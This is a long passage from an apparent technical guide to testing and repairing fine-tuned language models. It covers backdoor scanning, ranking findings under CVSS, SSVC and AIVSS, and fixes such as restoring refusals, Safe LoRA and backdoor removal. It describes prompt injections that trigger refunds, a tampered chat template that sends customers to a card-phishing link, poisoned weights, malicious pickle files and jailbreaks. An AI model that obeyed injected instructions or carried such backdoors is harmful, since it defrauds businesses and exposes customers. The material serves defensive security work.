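The team should next run the same candidate on the base model to find out whether the backdoor came from there. If the candidate works only on the fine-tuned model, the team should search its own training data for it and for similar strings. Finding it beside the same strange answer in several examples would be strong evidence of poisoning, and would show which supplier or customer the examples came from.

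A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor, but only for the kinds the scanner can detect. With the same assumptions and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 12 of the 98,900 models that passed would have a backdoor, so a pass would lower the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. If the scanner caught only half of the backdoors, a pass would lower the risk to about one in 2,000. For a backdoor it can't detect at all, such as one triggered by the course of a conversation, a pass would leave the risk almost unchanged.

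A team can reasonably let a model from a trusted source go forward if it passes the scan and the other checks. But a pass isn't a good reason to give a model from an unknown publisher access to customer records or a command line. Since fine-tuning and quantisation can both change whether a backdoor works, the team should scan the base model when it arrives and the finished model in the form it will deploy. The team should record the scanner, its version, the file hashes and the kinds of backdoor it tested for. It should report a clean result as "no fixed-answer backdoor found", because the scan can't support a claim of "no backdoor".

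## Which findings should be fixed first?

After the scans, a team may have a malicious file, several working prompt injections and a backdoor alarm that is probably false. It has to decide which of these findings should delay the release. Most security departments already rank flaws in ordinary software with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC or a combination of them. These systems work better for the files and software around a model than for the model's behaviour.

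### How security teams rank ordinary software flaws

All three systems usually start from a CVE number, which identifies one publicly known flaw. For example, CVE-2026-4372 identifies the Transformers flaw that let a configuration file run code.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now at version 4.0, rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The assessor first fills in eleven Base metrics. Five cover how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it depends on special conditions, what kind of account the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover damage to confidentiality, integrity (unauthorised changes) and availability, each scored once for the flawed system and once for connected systems. A score of 9.0 or more is critical,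 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

Threat metrics then adjust the score for whether working attack code exists, and Environmental metrics adjust it for the organisation's own set-up. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that both default to the worst case until someone fills them in. The US government's National Vulnerability Database supplies only the Base metrics, so the score most people see assumes the worst case on an unspecified system. The security company Rapid7 (2023) says the Base score measures severity and nobody should use it alone to judge risk.

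The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates this probability from about 1,400 signals that change daily, such as entries in databases of attack code, according to the training organisation SANS. Each flaw also gets a percentile. In a GitHub example (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means exploitation is very likely, and more likely than for 95% of other flaws. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it improves on the previous model by 23%, though the company helped create EPSS and builds the model.

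Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a version with five inputs: whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether they can automate the attack, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system, and the effect on public well-being. The possible decisions are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. "Act" means senior leaders get involved and the organisation fixes the flaw as soon as possible.

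On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to use a shorter version in directive BOD 26-04. It urged everyone else to adopt similar rules, Inside Privacy reports. The table, from CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, shows the deadlines for all 16 combinations of the shorter version's four inputs. "Exploited" means the flaw is on CISA's list of flaws attackers have used. "Exposed" means untrusted people can reach the system over a public network. The impact is total if attackers gain full control or can read everything on the system.

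| Exploited? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

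The same flaw can look urgent under one rating system and minor under another. CVE-2026-26133 was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) explains that instructions hidden in a file or email could alter the assistant's summaries. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26133* lists a high CVSS score of 7.1 but an EPSS probability of 0.05%. Its SSVC entries rate the flaw as not known to be exploited, not automatable and partial in impact. For an exposed system, the federal table would allow 60 days to fix it.

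EPSS figures also change over time. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives 0.43% for the same flaw on 21 June, nearly nine times Exploit Intel's figure. EPSS version 5 had come out six days earlier, and Exploit Intel's figure is undated, so a change of model may explain the gap.

### Where a model finding fits badly

Microsoft could give the Copilot flaw a CVE number and issue an update because Copilot is its own product. When a company finds a weakness in a model it fine-tuned itself, there is usually no supplier preparing a patch and no CVE number, so EPSS has no score for it. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04*, the agency publishes three of the four SSVC answers for every CVE, and the organisation only has to determine exposure. For a finding with no CVE, the team has to work out all four. The finding's absence from CISA's list of exploited flaws isn't reassuring either, because a flaw without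 a CVE number can't be listed there.

CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. An assessor can mark the attack as complex, but an injection that works in 12% of tries and one that works in 0.01% could get the same mark. SSVC accounts for this slightly better because its definition of partial impact includes a low random chance of total control, but it doesn't specify how low.

The rate also matters differently for attacks and accidents. An attacker can keep retrying, so an attack may succeed even if its rate per try is low. The number of accidents, such as the model repeating a customer's address, depends on how many ordinary conversations take place. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tool that answers 30 questions a day leaks about once a year, and one that answers 20,000 leaks about twice a day.

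Most of all, the harm depends on what the model can access. An instruction hidden in an email may lead to a silly summary in one product and a payment in another, even when both use the same weights. Giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs is called "excessive agency". Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that it rose from sixth to third in the 2026 list of main language model risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

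Some findings do not fit CVSS. Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, argues that CVSS still works for many security flaws in AI products. For harmful or misleading answers, which may not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, it recommends a scale based on the worst outcomes for the particular product and its users. That seems right for a lending assistant that cites applicants' religion to justify refusing loans. No lender should release such an assistant, even though it has not leaked or altered any data.

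### Two schemes made for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom the model has. Its current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M.

C is the CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: acting without human approval, powerful tools, control by ordinary language, use of surrounding context, variable behaviour, poor traceability, memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

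In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but F is 6.5, so the formula gives

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1,

which is high. OWASP interprets a large rise like this as a sign that the danger comes from the agent's freedom, and advises restricting the agent before working on the flaw itself. This is useful advice even for a team that never calculates the score.

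AIVSS has some drawbacks for ordering findings. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but after the adjustment seven are critical and three are high. OWASP also says that teams should treat scores within one band as equal, so those seven have no order among them. M can also lower scores too far. Because it multiplies the whole score, strong protection limits even the worst possible flaw to 6.7, or medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong protection as provisional. The formula also omits the success rate.

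Microsoft's classification assigns severity levels without calculating a score. The company introduced it in August 2023 to give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss the impact of a reported issue. The table shows the parts most relevant to a fine-tuned model. "Important" is the level below "critical".

| Type of flaw | What it affects | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Takes another user's data or acts on their behalf, with no click | Critical |
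| Prompt injection | The same, but a user has to click something | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only the text of the answer | Content-related issue, with no severity level |
| Poisoned model or training data | Decisions about other users, or content they see | Critical |
| Poisoned model or training data | Only the attacker | Low |
| Reconstruction of a training record | Confidential data | Important |
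| Reconstruction of a training record | General data | Moderate |
| Reconstruction of a training record | Public data | Low |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any system prompt | Out of scope |

Two Copilot flaws show how Microsoft's severity ratings differ from CVSS. According to STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), CVE-2026-26133 needed user action and scored 7.1, while CVE-2026-26136 needed none and scored 7.5. CVSS puts both in its high band, but Microsoft rated the first important and the second critical, consistent with its rule about clicks.

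Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but gives no thresholds. It counts a leak of training data only if the attacker can be confident enough that the data is real. Microsoft's scheme is probably the better starting point for a company's own triage, because it depends mainly on whom the flaw harms and what data it exposes. The company still has to add the success rate.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

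Microsoft's bug-bounty programme typically pays no reward for reports of prompt injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts or content-related issues. A user who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive that no one else sees has not breached the system's security.

Some developers of the most capable models treat jailbreaks more like security flaws. When Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model, it published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the draft to 30 June 2026 and describes it as an attempt at industry consensus. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker,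 its scope and how easy it is to use.

The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different harms. Jailbreaking a model that can build cyberattacks may give an attacker an ability that is hard to get elsewhere. Jailbreaking a small support model offers much less, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. For most fine-tuned products, a jailbreak is therefore serious if it harms someone other than the user, or if it unlocks tools, private data or specialist knowledge that the user couldn't otherwise get. Other jailbreaks should be given the same priority as complaints about content.

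Few published studies measure how consistently people score AI findings, but there is testimony that they disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports from his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for a fix. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so a less established researcher would probably fare worse. Both sides have a stake in the rating, because a higher one makes the finder's work look more important and puts a greater burden on the company.

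In OWASP's own example, a half-point disagreement could change the finding's label. OWASP gives the assistant with the shifting goals a full point for modifying itself. Under its scoring guide, an agent earns a full point if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point if it can only change its own prompts or configuration. This assistant has no relevant tools and only drifts towards new goals, so another assessor could reasonably give it half a point. F would then fall to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, which is medium instead of high. Having two people score a finding separately and then compare their reasons is more informative than having one person calculate the score to a decimal place.

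### A triage order

The order below leaves severity until last, because it depends on the answers to the earlier steps.

1. Confirm the finding and repeat it. JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had still reached the US government's database, and one had a severity score of 10, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. A score is therefore no evidence that a flaw exists. Automated judges make mistakes too, so a person should read the answer or the record of tool calls, then reproduce the result on the exact files the company plans to release.

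2. Find the cause. It may lie in a downloaded file, the base model, the fine-tuning or the software around the model. Running the same test on the base model separates some of these. Ten successful prompts with one cause make one finding, and a cause in a shared base model affects every product built on it.

3. Establish who can reach it. The list of users is often too short. If the model reads incoming email, anyone who can send an email can attempt a prompt injection, whether or not they have an account.

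4. Measure the success rate, and record the number of tries along with it. A result of 24 successes in 200 tries gives a rate of 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. The team also needs to know how many tries one person can make before the product blocks them.

5. List what the model can do. The list should come from the permissions on the server, since a line in the system prompt forbidding refunds does not prevent them. For each tool, write down the largest action the model can take without human approval and whether anyone can undo it.

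6. Set the severity and the deadline. For a product already in use, the federal table offers reasonable starting deadlines. Before release the decision is simpler, because the company can wait.

The team should record its confidence in the evidence for each finding separately from the finding's severity. Version 3.1 of CVSS had an optional metric, Report Confidence, that lowered a score when the report was doubtful. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the metrics that the new version dropped. The change makes sense, because a single number can't distinguish a severe defect that probably doesn't exist from a minor one that certainly does. The team should investigate the severe defect and fix the minor one when an engineer is free.

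### What should block a release

A team can combine severity and confidence in a table. "Confirmed" means a person has reproduced the harm or verified the defect directly. "Plausible" means there is specific evidence to follow up, such as a candidate trigger that changes the model's answers. "Weak" means there is only a label or score, without reproducible evidence.

| Severity if the finding is real | Confirmed | Plausible | Weak |
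|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Block the release | Block it during the investigation | Investigate by a fixed date |
| High | Block the release | Investigate before release | Investigate by a fixed date |
| Medium | Fix by a fixed date | Investigate after release | Record it |
| Low | Fix when convenient, or accept | Record it | Close it |

A malicious file or a deliberately altered template should block the release whatever its score, because someone has already attacked the company and may have altered other parts of the same download. A required test that failed to run or finish should also block the release, because the team doesn't know what it would have found. If a manager decides to release despite a blocking finding, a named person should accept the risk in writing, with a date when that acceptance expires.

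OWASP recommends that a small release committee approve high-risk agents before deployment. It also recommends a new assessment whenever the tools, model or memory change. The second recommendation matters more for a small company, which may not have enough people for a committee but can connect a new tool in an afternoon.

### A support model that can issue refunds

Suppose a shop downloads a copy of a well-known open-weight model from an unfamiliar account and fine-tunes it on old support conversations. The finished model will write 20,000 replies a day to logged-in customers. It can look up a customer's orders and refund each order once, up to $200, without human approval. Testing produces six findings.

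| Rank | Finding | Severity if real | Confidence | Blocks release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code in a pickle file that opens a connection to an outside server | Critical | Confirmed | Yes |
| 2 | Instruction in the chat template that sends customers to an outside website to "verify" their card | Critical | Confirmed | Yes |
| 3 | Prompt injection that triggers refunds in 12% of tries | High | Confirmed | Yes |
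| 4 | Real customer's record, repeated once in 10,000 samples | High | Leak confirmed, rate uncertain | Yes |
| 5 | "Suspicious" verdict from a backdoor scanner, with no trigger | Critical | Weak | Not by itself |
| 6 | Jailbreak that yields only offensive text | Low | Confirmed | No |

**The pickle file** comes first because it can give an attacker control of any machine that loads it. OWASP gives a CVSS score of 9.3 to a similar case, a compromised software library. The federal table would be badly misleading here because it allows 60 days, or even until the next major upgrade, if the server is not exposed and the file is not on CISA's list. This file is itself an attack, so it can't wait as long as a flaw that an attacker might one day discover. If anyone has loaded it outside an isolated machine, the company has a security incident to deal with that day.

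**The chat template** takes no skill to exploit once the product is running. It adds its instruction to every conversation, so many customers could see the false link on the first day. It ranks below the pickle file only because a customer still has to follow the link and enter a card number. Restoring the original template takes minutes, so an engineer may well finish this fix first.

**The refund injection** shows how much the formal scores depend on judgement. An attacker needs an ordinary customer account and no help from anyone else, and can make only limited changes. OWASP lists a CVSS score of 5.3 for that combination. Giving the model a full point each for acting alone, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving variably, and half a point each for its tools, context, traceability and memory, makes F equal to 5. The AIVSS score is then

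5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.6,

which is high. An assessor who counted the $200 limit as partial protection would multiply by 0.83 and get 6.3, or medium. Either score would be the same if the attack worked in 90% of tries.

The practical risk justifies a "high" rating even without the formula. A customer who makes 24 independent tries has a 95% chance of getting a refund on an order they intend to keep. If 500 customers copied the method from a forum, the shop could lose up to $100,000 before anyone noticed. The finding would be critical if the model could send refunds to any card, because attackers would no longer have to buy anything first.

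**The customer record** leaked once in 10,000 test prompts, which would mean about two leaks a day at this volume if the test prompts resemble real messages. Because this estimate rests on a single leak, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 395,000 to one in 1,800, or from one leak every 20 days to 11 a day. The leak itself is not in doubt, because the team found the record in its training data. An attacker who supplies the beginning of a record might obtain the rest much more often. If the shop classes customer records as confidential, the leak is "important" under Microsoft's scheme. A company could reasonably rank it above the refunds, since money is easier to recover than an address that a stranger has read. Both findings block the release, so their order matters only if the same engineer has to deal with both.

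**The backdoor verdict** would be critical if it were right, but the label alone is almost no evidence of a backdoor, since Neural Sentinel gave it to every clean model in Tanveer's test. A much better reason to distrust these weights is that they came in the same download as a malicious file and an altered template. The shop should discard the whole download and start again from the developer's official release, whether or not the scanner was right.

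Once the shop has fine-tuned the official model, the 12% and one-in-10,000 figures come from weights it no longer plans to use. The new model may have inherited or learned the same faults, so both findings remain open, but the team should measure them again before spending weeks on either.

**The jailbreak** produces text that only the person asking for it will see, so the shop can record the problem and release the model without fixing it. The shop would need to reconsider if the model's replies appeared on a public page or went to other customers.

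### The same findings without the refund tool

Now suppose the shop removes the model's permission to issue refunds. The shop has to do this on the server, so that the payment system rejects any refund request the model makes.

| Finding | Rank with the tool | Rank without it | Severity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | 1 | 1 | Critical |
| Chat template | 2 | 2 | Critical |
| Customer record | 4 | 3 | High |
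| Backdoor verdict | 5 | 4 | High if real |
| Refund injection | 3 | 5 | Low |
| Offensive text | 6 | 6 | Low |

The refund injection falls from third place to fifth, although nobody has changed the weights and the model still follows the hidden instruction in 12% of tries. The worst result is now a false message that the shop has issued a refund. That could mislead a customer, so the finding stays just above the offensive text. Its CVSS score would be 0 because it no longer affects any system. The AIVSS formula would still produce 2.9, with F at 3, only because the model has traits such as memory and variable behaviour.

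A backdoor could also do less harm, since a hidden trigger could no longer move money, though it could still make the model mislead customers. The pickle file, the template and the customer record are as serious as before, so the shop still can't release the model. It should keep the refund injection and its measured rate on the list, and rank it again before anyone reconnects the tool.

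## What fixes a defect, and does the fix hold?

A malicious file is the easiest defect to fix, because a team can replace the file and confirm the replacement with a hash. Repairs to the weights are less certain. Several cut a measured failure rate almost to zero, but only on the kinds of input the researchers tested, and some make the model worse at its intended task.

### Bad files

The team should delete the whole download, including copies in caches, container images and backups, and fetch the model again from the developer's own repository. If the new hashes match the developer's, the team has the files the developer published, without the malicious code.

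Cleaning the old download is riskier than replacing it with a clean copy. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the code but copies any backdoor in the weights. Restoring the original chat template removes an added instruction but leaves any program at the end of a GGUF file. These partial repairs make sense only when no clean copy exists, or when the team made the altered file itself and knows what changed.

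A tampered template can also affect the weights. Fine-tuning software often uses the template to format the training examples, so an instruction hidden in the template may have appeared in every example. If it did, the team should restore the template and then fine-tune again from the base model.

### Lost refusals

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, but they are often easy to restore. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In their repair experiments, ten examples of refusals brought the rate down to 0% after similar damage, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples.

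The researchers think the damaged model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they forced answers to begin with "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, the rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This evidence is only suggestive, because a refusal is the natural way to continue almost any sentence that starts with an apology.

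Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data can prevent some of the loss. Suppose a share q of the examples are harmful requests like t, each paired with a refusal. Using the gradients from the earlier sections, a training step now changes the error on t by about

−η [(1 − q) g(t) · g(D) + q ‖g(t)‖²].

The first term can be negative, which is how harmless data weakens refusals. The second term is zero or positive, and it grows as the model gets worse at refusing t. A small share of refusal examples can therefore offset the effect of a lot of ordinary data, but only for requests that resemble t.

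Choosing the ordinary data carefully is a weaker protection. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety and trained a model on the 100 that conflicted least. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

A team can also repair the model after fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals by training on a single example, which paired a request for help bypassing security checks with a polite refusal. They selected the example from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times. The table compares this method with others on a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned to write database queries.

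| Method | Harmful requests answered | Score on the database task | Extra processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4% | 99.4 | None |
| Lisa: adds safety data during fine-tuning | 12.0% | 94.3 | 12 minutes |
| Antidote: removes weights linked to harm | 10.8% | 92.5 | 2 minutes |
| ConstrainedSFT: limits changes to the first words of answers | 3.3% | 98.5 | 15 minutes |
| DirectionAlign: resets some weights to their old values | 2.1% | 96.8 | 80 minutes |
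| STAR-DSS: adjusts the training signal token by token | 0.0% | 99.0 | 147 minutes |
| One safety example | 0.0% | 99.4 | 1 minute |

The method also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. The rate fell from 12.4% to zero, and the task score fell from 100 to 99.8.

The repair mostly returned each model to roughly its original rate of answering harmful requests, although the paper describes this as full recovery. Mistral 7B answered 23.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 98.5% after training on harmful examples and 16.4% after the repair. The zeros in the table come from 330 plain requests, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and they don't measure how the repaired model responds to jailbreaks.

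Restoring the base model's behaviour is also not enough if the base model was already failing. The loan model in Seth and colleagues' study refused only 8.3% of discriminatory prompts before fine-tuning. A team with that problem needs examples of lawful and unlawful lending decisions, because a general refusal about computer security is unlikely to help.

These repairs can have side effects. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Llama, most scores on general tasks changed by less than four points, but one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The tests used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so they would not reveal whether a model had started refusing ordinary customers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which surveys this research, lists needless refusals and reduced usefulness as known side effects. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that direct preference optimisation, which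 trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, restored the most safety in most cases but made the models less useful.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Ordinary LoRA gives some protection, but less as the dataset grows. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

Safe LoRA tries to keep the adapter from disturbing the weights that matter for safety. It starts with the difference

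V = W(after safety training) − W(before),

and treats the directions in V as the ones that carry safety. Once fine-tuning is over, it calculates the part of each change BA that lies along those directions. If that part differs too much from BA, Safe LoRA keeps only that part; otherwise, it leaves BA alone. This takes no further training or data, but it does require the weights from before safety training, which some developers don't publish.

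Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA independently in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Each cell below shows task accuracy, then the share of answers that a judge labelled harmful.

| Model and training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate version | Safe LoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
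| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, school maths | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

In the first row, a team could halve the harmful answers and lose less than one point of accuracy, but pushing for the lowest harm rate would lower accuracy by nearly 19 points. Qwen3 4B improved on both measures, while Qwen3 8B got worse on both. The results vary too much for a team to adopt Safe LoRA without testing it on its own model and task.

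Methods of this kind also depend on reasonably clean data. When a Llama model was fine-tuned on harmless data with SaLoRA, a related method that acts during training, its refusal rate rose from 82% to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). When 5% of the training data consisted of harmful questions with harmful answers, attacks on the SaLoRA models still succeeded 84% of the time for Llama and 88% for Qwen, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA.

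The best method can depend on how much of the fine-tuning data is harmful. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), Lisa did worse than ordinary LoRA on harmless data, but when 30% of the examples were harmful, it cut the attack success rate from 38.5% to 18.6%.

If the team still has the base model and the training data, restarting the fine-tuning is usually the simplest fix. The team can remove bad examples, mix in refusals suited to the product and use a lower learning rate. A quick repair to the finished model is more useful when retraining would take too long or the cause of the defect is unclear.

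### Jailbreaks inherited from the base model

Restoring a fine-tuned model's refusals does little against an attacker who has the base model. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data. On models derived from Llama 2 7B, the transfer success rate of their attack fell only from 69.6% to 66.6%. Circuit Breaker, which alters the model's internal activations to interrupt harmful answers, lowered it to 54.6%.

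Their own defence, PGP-Guard, brought it down to 18.2%. Across all eight base models, it left rates between 16.4% and 33.8%. The company applies it to the base model before fine-tuning, by rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the answers unchanged. Part of each layer calculates W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. If P is a matrix that reorders a list, then

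(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

so the company can replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. PGP-Guard also multiplies some numbers in the attention calculation and divides others by the same amounts, so that the effects cancel out. The company chooses the reordering and scaling at random and keeps them secret.

The transformed model answers exactly as the original does, so the same jailbreaks work on it until fine-tuning begins. The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, but it isn't clear how. Reordering alone should make almost no difference, because training adjusts each unit by the same rule whatever its position. Scaling could matter, since it changes how much a training step affects the attention calculation. Testing reordering and scaling separately would show where the protection comes from.

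Task performance changed little. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid programs fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one coding task and from 100% to 96.1% on another. Attackers who guessed the secret at random and built their own fine-tuned copies did little better than those who ignored it. Their best success rate in ten guesses averaged 29.9% across three base models, and each guess took about 12 hours of processor time.

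An attacker who obtained the protected weights could closely approximate the secret. The main tests also assumed that the attacker could not query the product while preparing the prompts. Without PGP-Guard, such queries raised the attack's success rate on the Llama 2 7B models to between 75% and 85%. PGP-Guard takes few resources, so a company that holds the weights could try it, but the same team designed the attack and the defence. The company should test it against other attacks and still limit how often users can query the model.

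### Removing a backdoor

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a text model, as with the speech models in Krčo and colleagues' study. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that safety training left average attack success rates of 1% to 3% on one Gemma and two Qwen models, but 53% to 54% on two Llama models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a single safety example cut a backdoor's success rate on a Llama 3 model from 92.7% to zero. The studies differed in the trigger, the training data and the strength of the backdoor, so a team can't assume that a backdoor in its own model would be as easy to remove as the one in Zhang and colleagues' study.

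Three more specialised methods do better in their developers' tests.

**Lethe** merges the suspect model with a clean one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, train the clean model from a trusted earlier version, using about 10% of the clean training data, and then blend the two sets of weights. The simplest blend is

W(merged) = t × W(clean) + (1 − t) × W(suspect),

where t is between 0 and 1. By default, Lethe uses a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The merging does most of the work.

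**The dummy-backdoor method** plants a second backdoor and then removes it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first train the model to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger they chose, then train it to refuse those requests even with the trigger present. Backdoors that serve the same purpose cause similar changes in the model's activations, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one.

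**Neuron pruning** suppresses the neurons that respond to a trigger. Neurons are the small units within a model's layers. Li and colleagues search for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless, and compare each neuron's activity with and without those strings. Then they take the neurons whose activity changes most and multiply their weights by a number close to zero. On average, this affected 0.1% of neurons.

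| Method | What the team needs | Backdoor success before and after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | A clean earlier version and some clean training data | 100% to 3% for one attack on Llama 2; 75% to 16% for a chat attack on DeepSeek-R1 7B | Unsuitable if the earlier version has the backdoor too |
| Dummy backdoor | Knowledge of what the backdoor does | 78–93% to 1–7% for three triggers on Llama 3.1 8B | Did not reliably remove a backdoor with a different purpose |
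| Neuron pruning | The weights, and a search that finds a working trigger | 65% to 3% on average across five models | The search looks only for backdoors that bypass refusals |

The fixes mostly preserved performance on clean inputs. Lethe usually lowered accuracy by less than three points, though one DeepSeek chat model's accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. The dummy-backdoor method slightly improved the Llama model's usefulness score but lowered Mistral's from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Pruning kept about 97% of normal performance, but suppressing the neurons too strongly made the models' performance on ordinary tasks collapse.

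A company may also get worse results than these. Li and colleagues accepted a string as a trigger only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real one, which nobody can check without knowing the real trigger. Iwahana and colleagues judged answers by searching for refusal phrases, which can give wrong verdicts, and did not test backdoors designed to resist their method. Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against such a backdoor by first subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored model. Lethe then left attack success rates of 9% to 15%.

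Replacing the base model is often safer than repairing it. The researchers could test their repairs because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A company with only a scanner's warning can't run that test, so it wouldn't know whether a repair had worked. If it has the clean earlier version and clean data that Lethe needs, it can fine-tune that version instead and never use the suspect weights.

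A replacement has to come from a source the team has reason to trust, and it needs the full set of tests because it will have its own weaknesses. The team should find out where the backdoor came from before reusing the training data. If poisoned examples caused it, fine-tuning a new base model on the same data will plant the backdoor again. Repairing the old model makes most sense when the team knows the trigger and needs a temporary fix, for instance because a replacement would take months, as DoorDash expected for one of its models.

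### Memorised records

If a model repeats a customer's record, the team should delete that record and its duplicates from the training data, then fine-tune again from the base model. Continuing to train the leaking model is less reliable, because further training can stop the model from outputting information without removing it from the weights.

Fine-tuning is easier to undo when it is stored in a separate LoRA adapter, because the base model's weights have not changed and deleting the adapter removes everything that fine-tuning added. If the team has merged the adapter, it needs the original base model and must also delete every merged, quantised or backed-up copy. Deleting an uploaded training file from a provider's storage does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

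Retraining without the leaked record removes that record but not the conditions that caused the leak, so other records may be just as exposed. The team should reduce duplicates and the number of passes through the data, then measure the exposure of new canaries. If the base model also produces the record, the leak predates fine-tuning, and the team needs a different base model or a way to block the answer.

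### Measures outside the model

Filters, limited permissions and human approval can make a product safer without removing the defect from the weights. They are often the quickest response. For prompt injection they may be the main one, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction that the model has learned to ignore.

An input filter checks a prompt before the model answers. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small network built for one fine-tuned model, based on how fine-tuning changed its activations. The network triggers a refusal for harmful prompts and lets the model answer the rest. On previously unseen models, harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. Because the filter checks only the prompt, it is unlikely to stop a harmless question that leads the model to leak an address.

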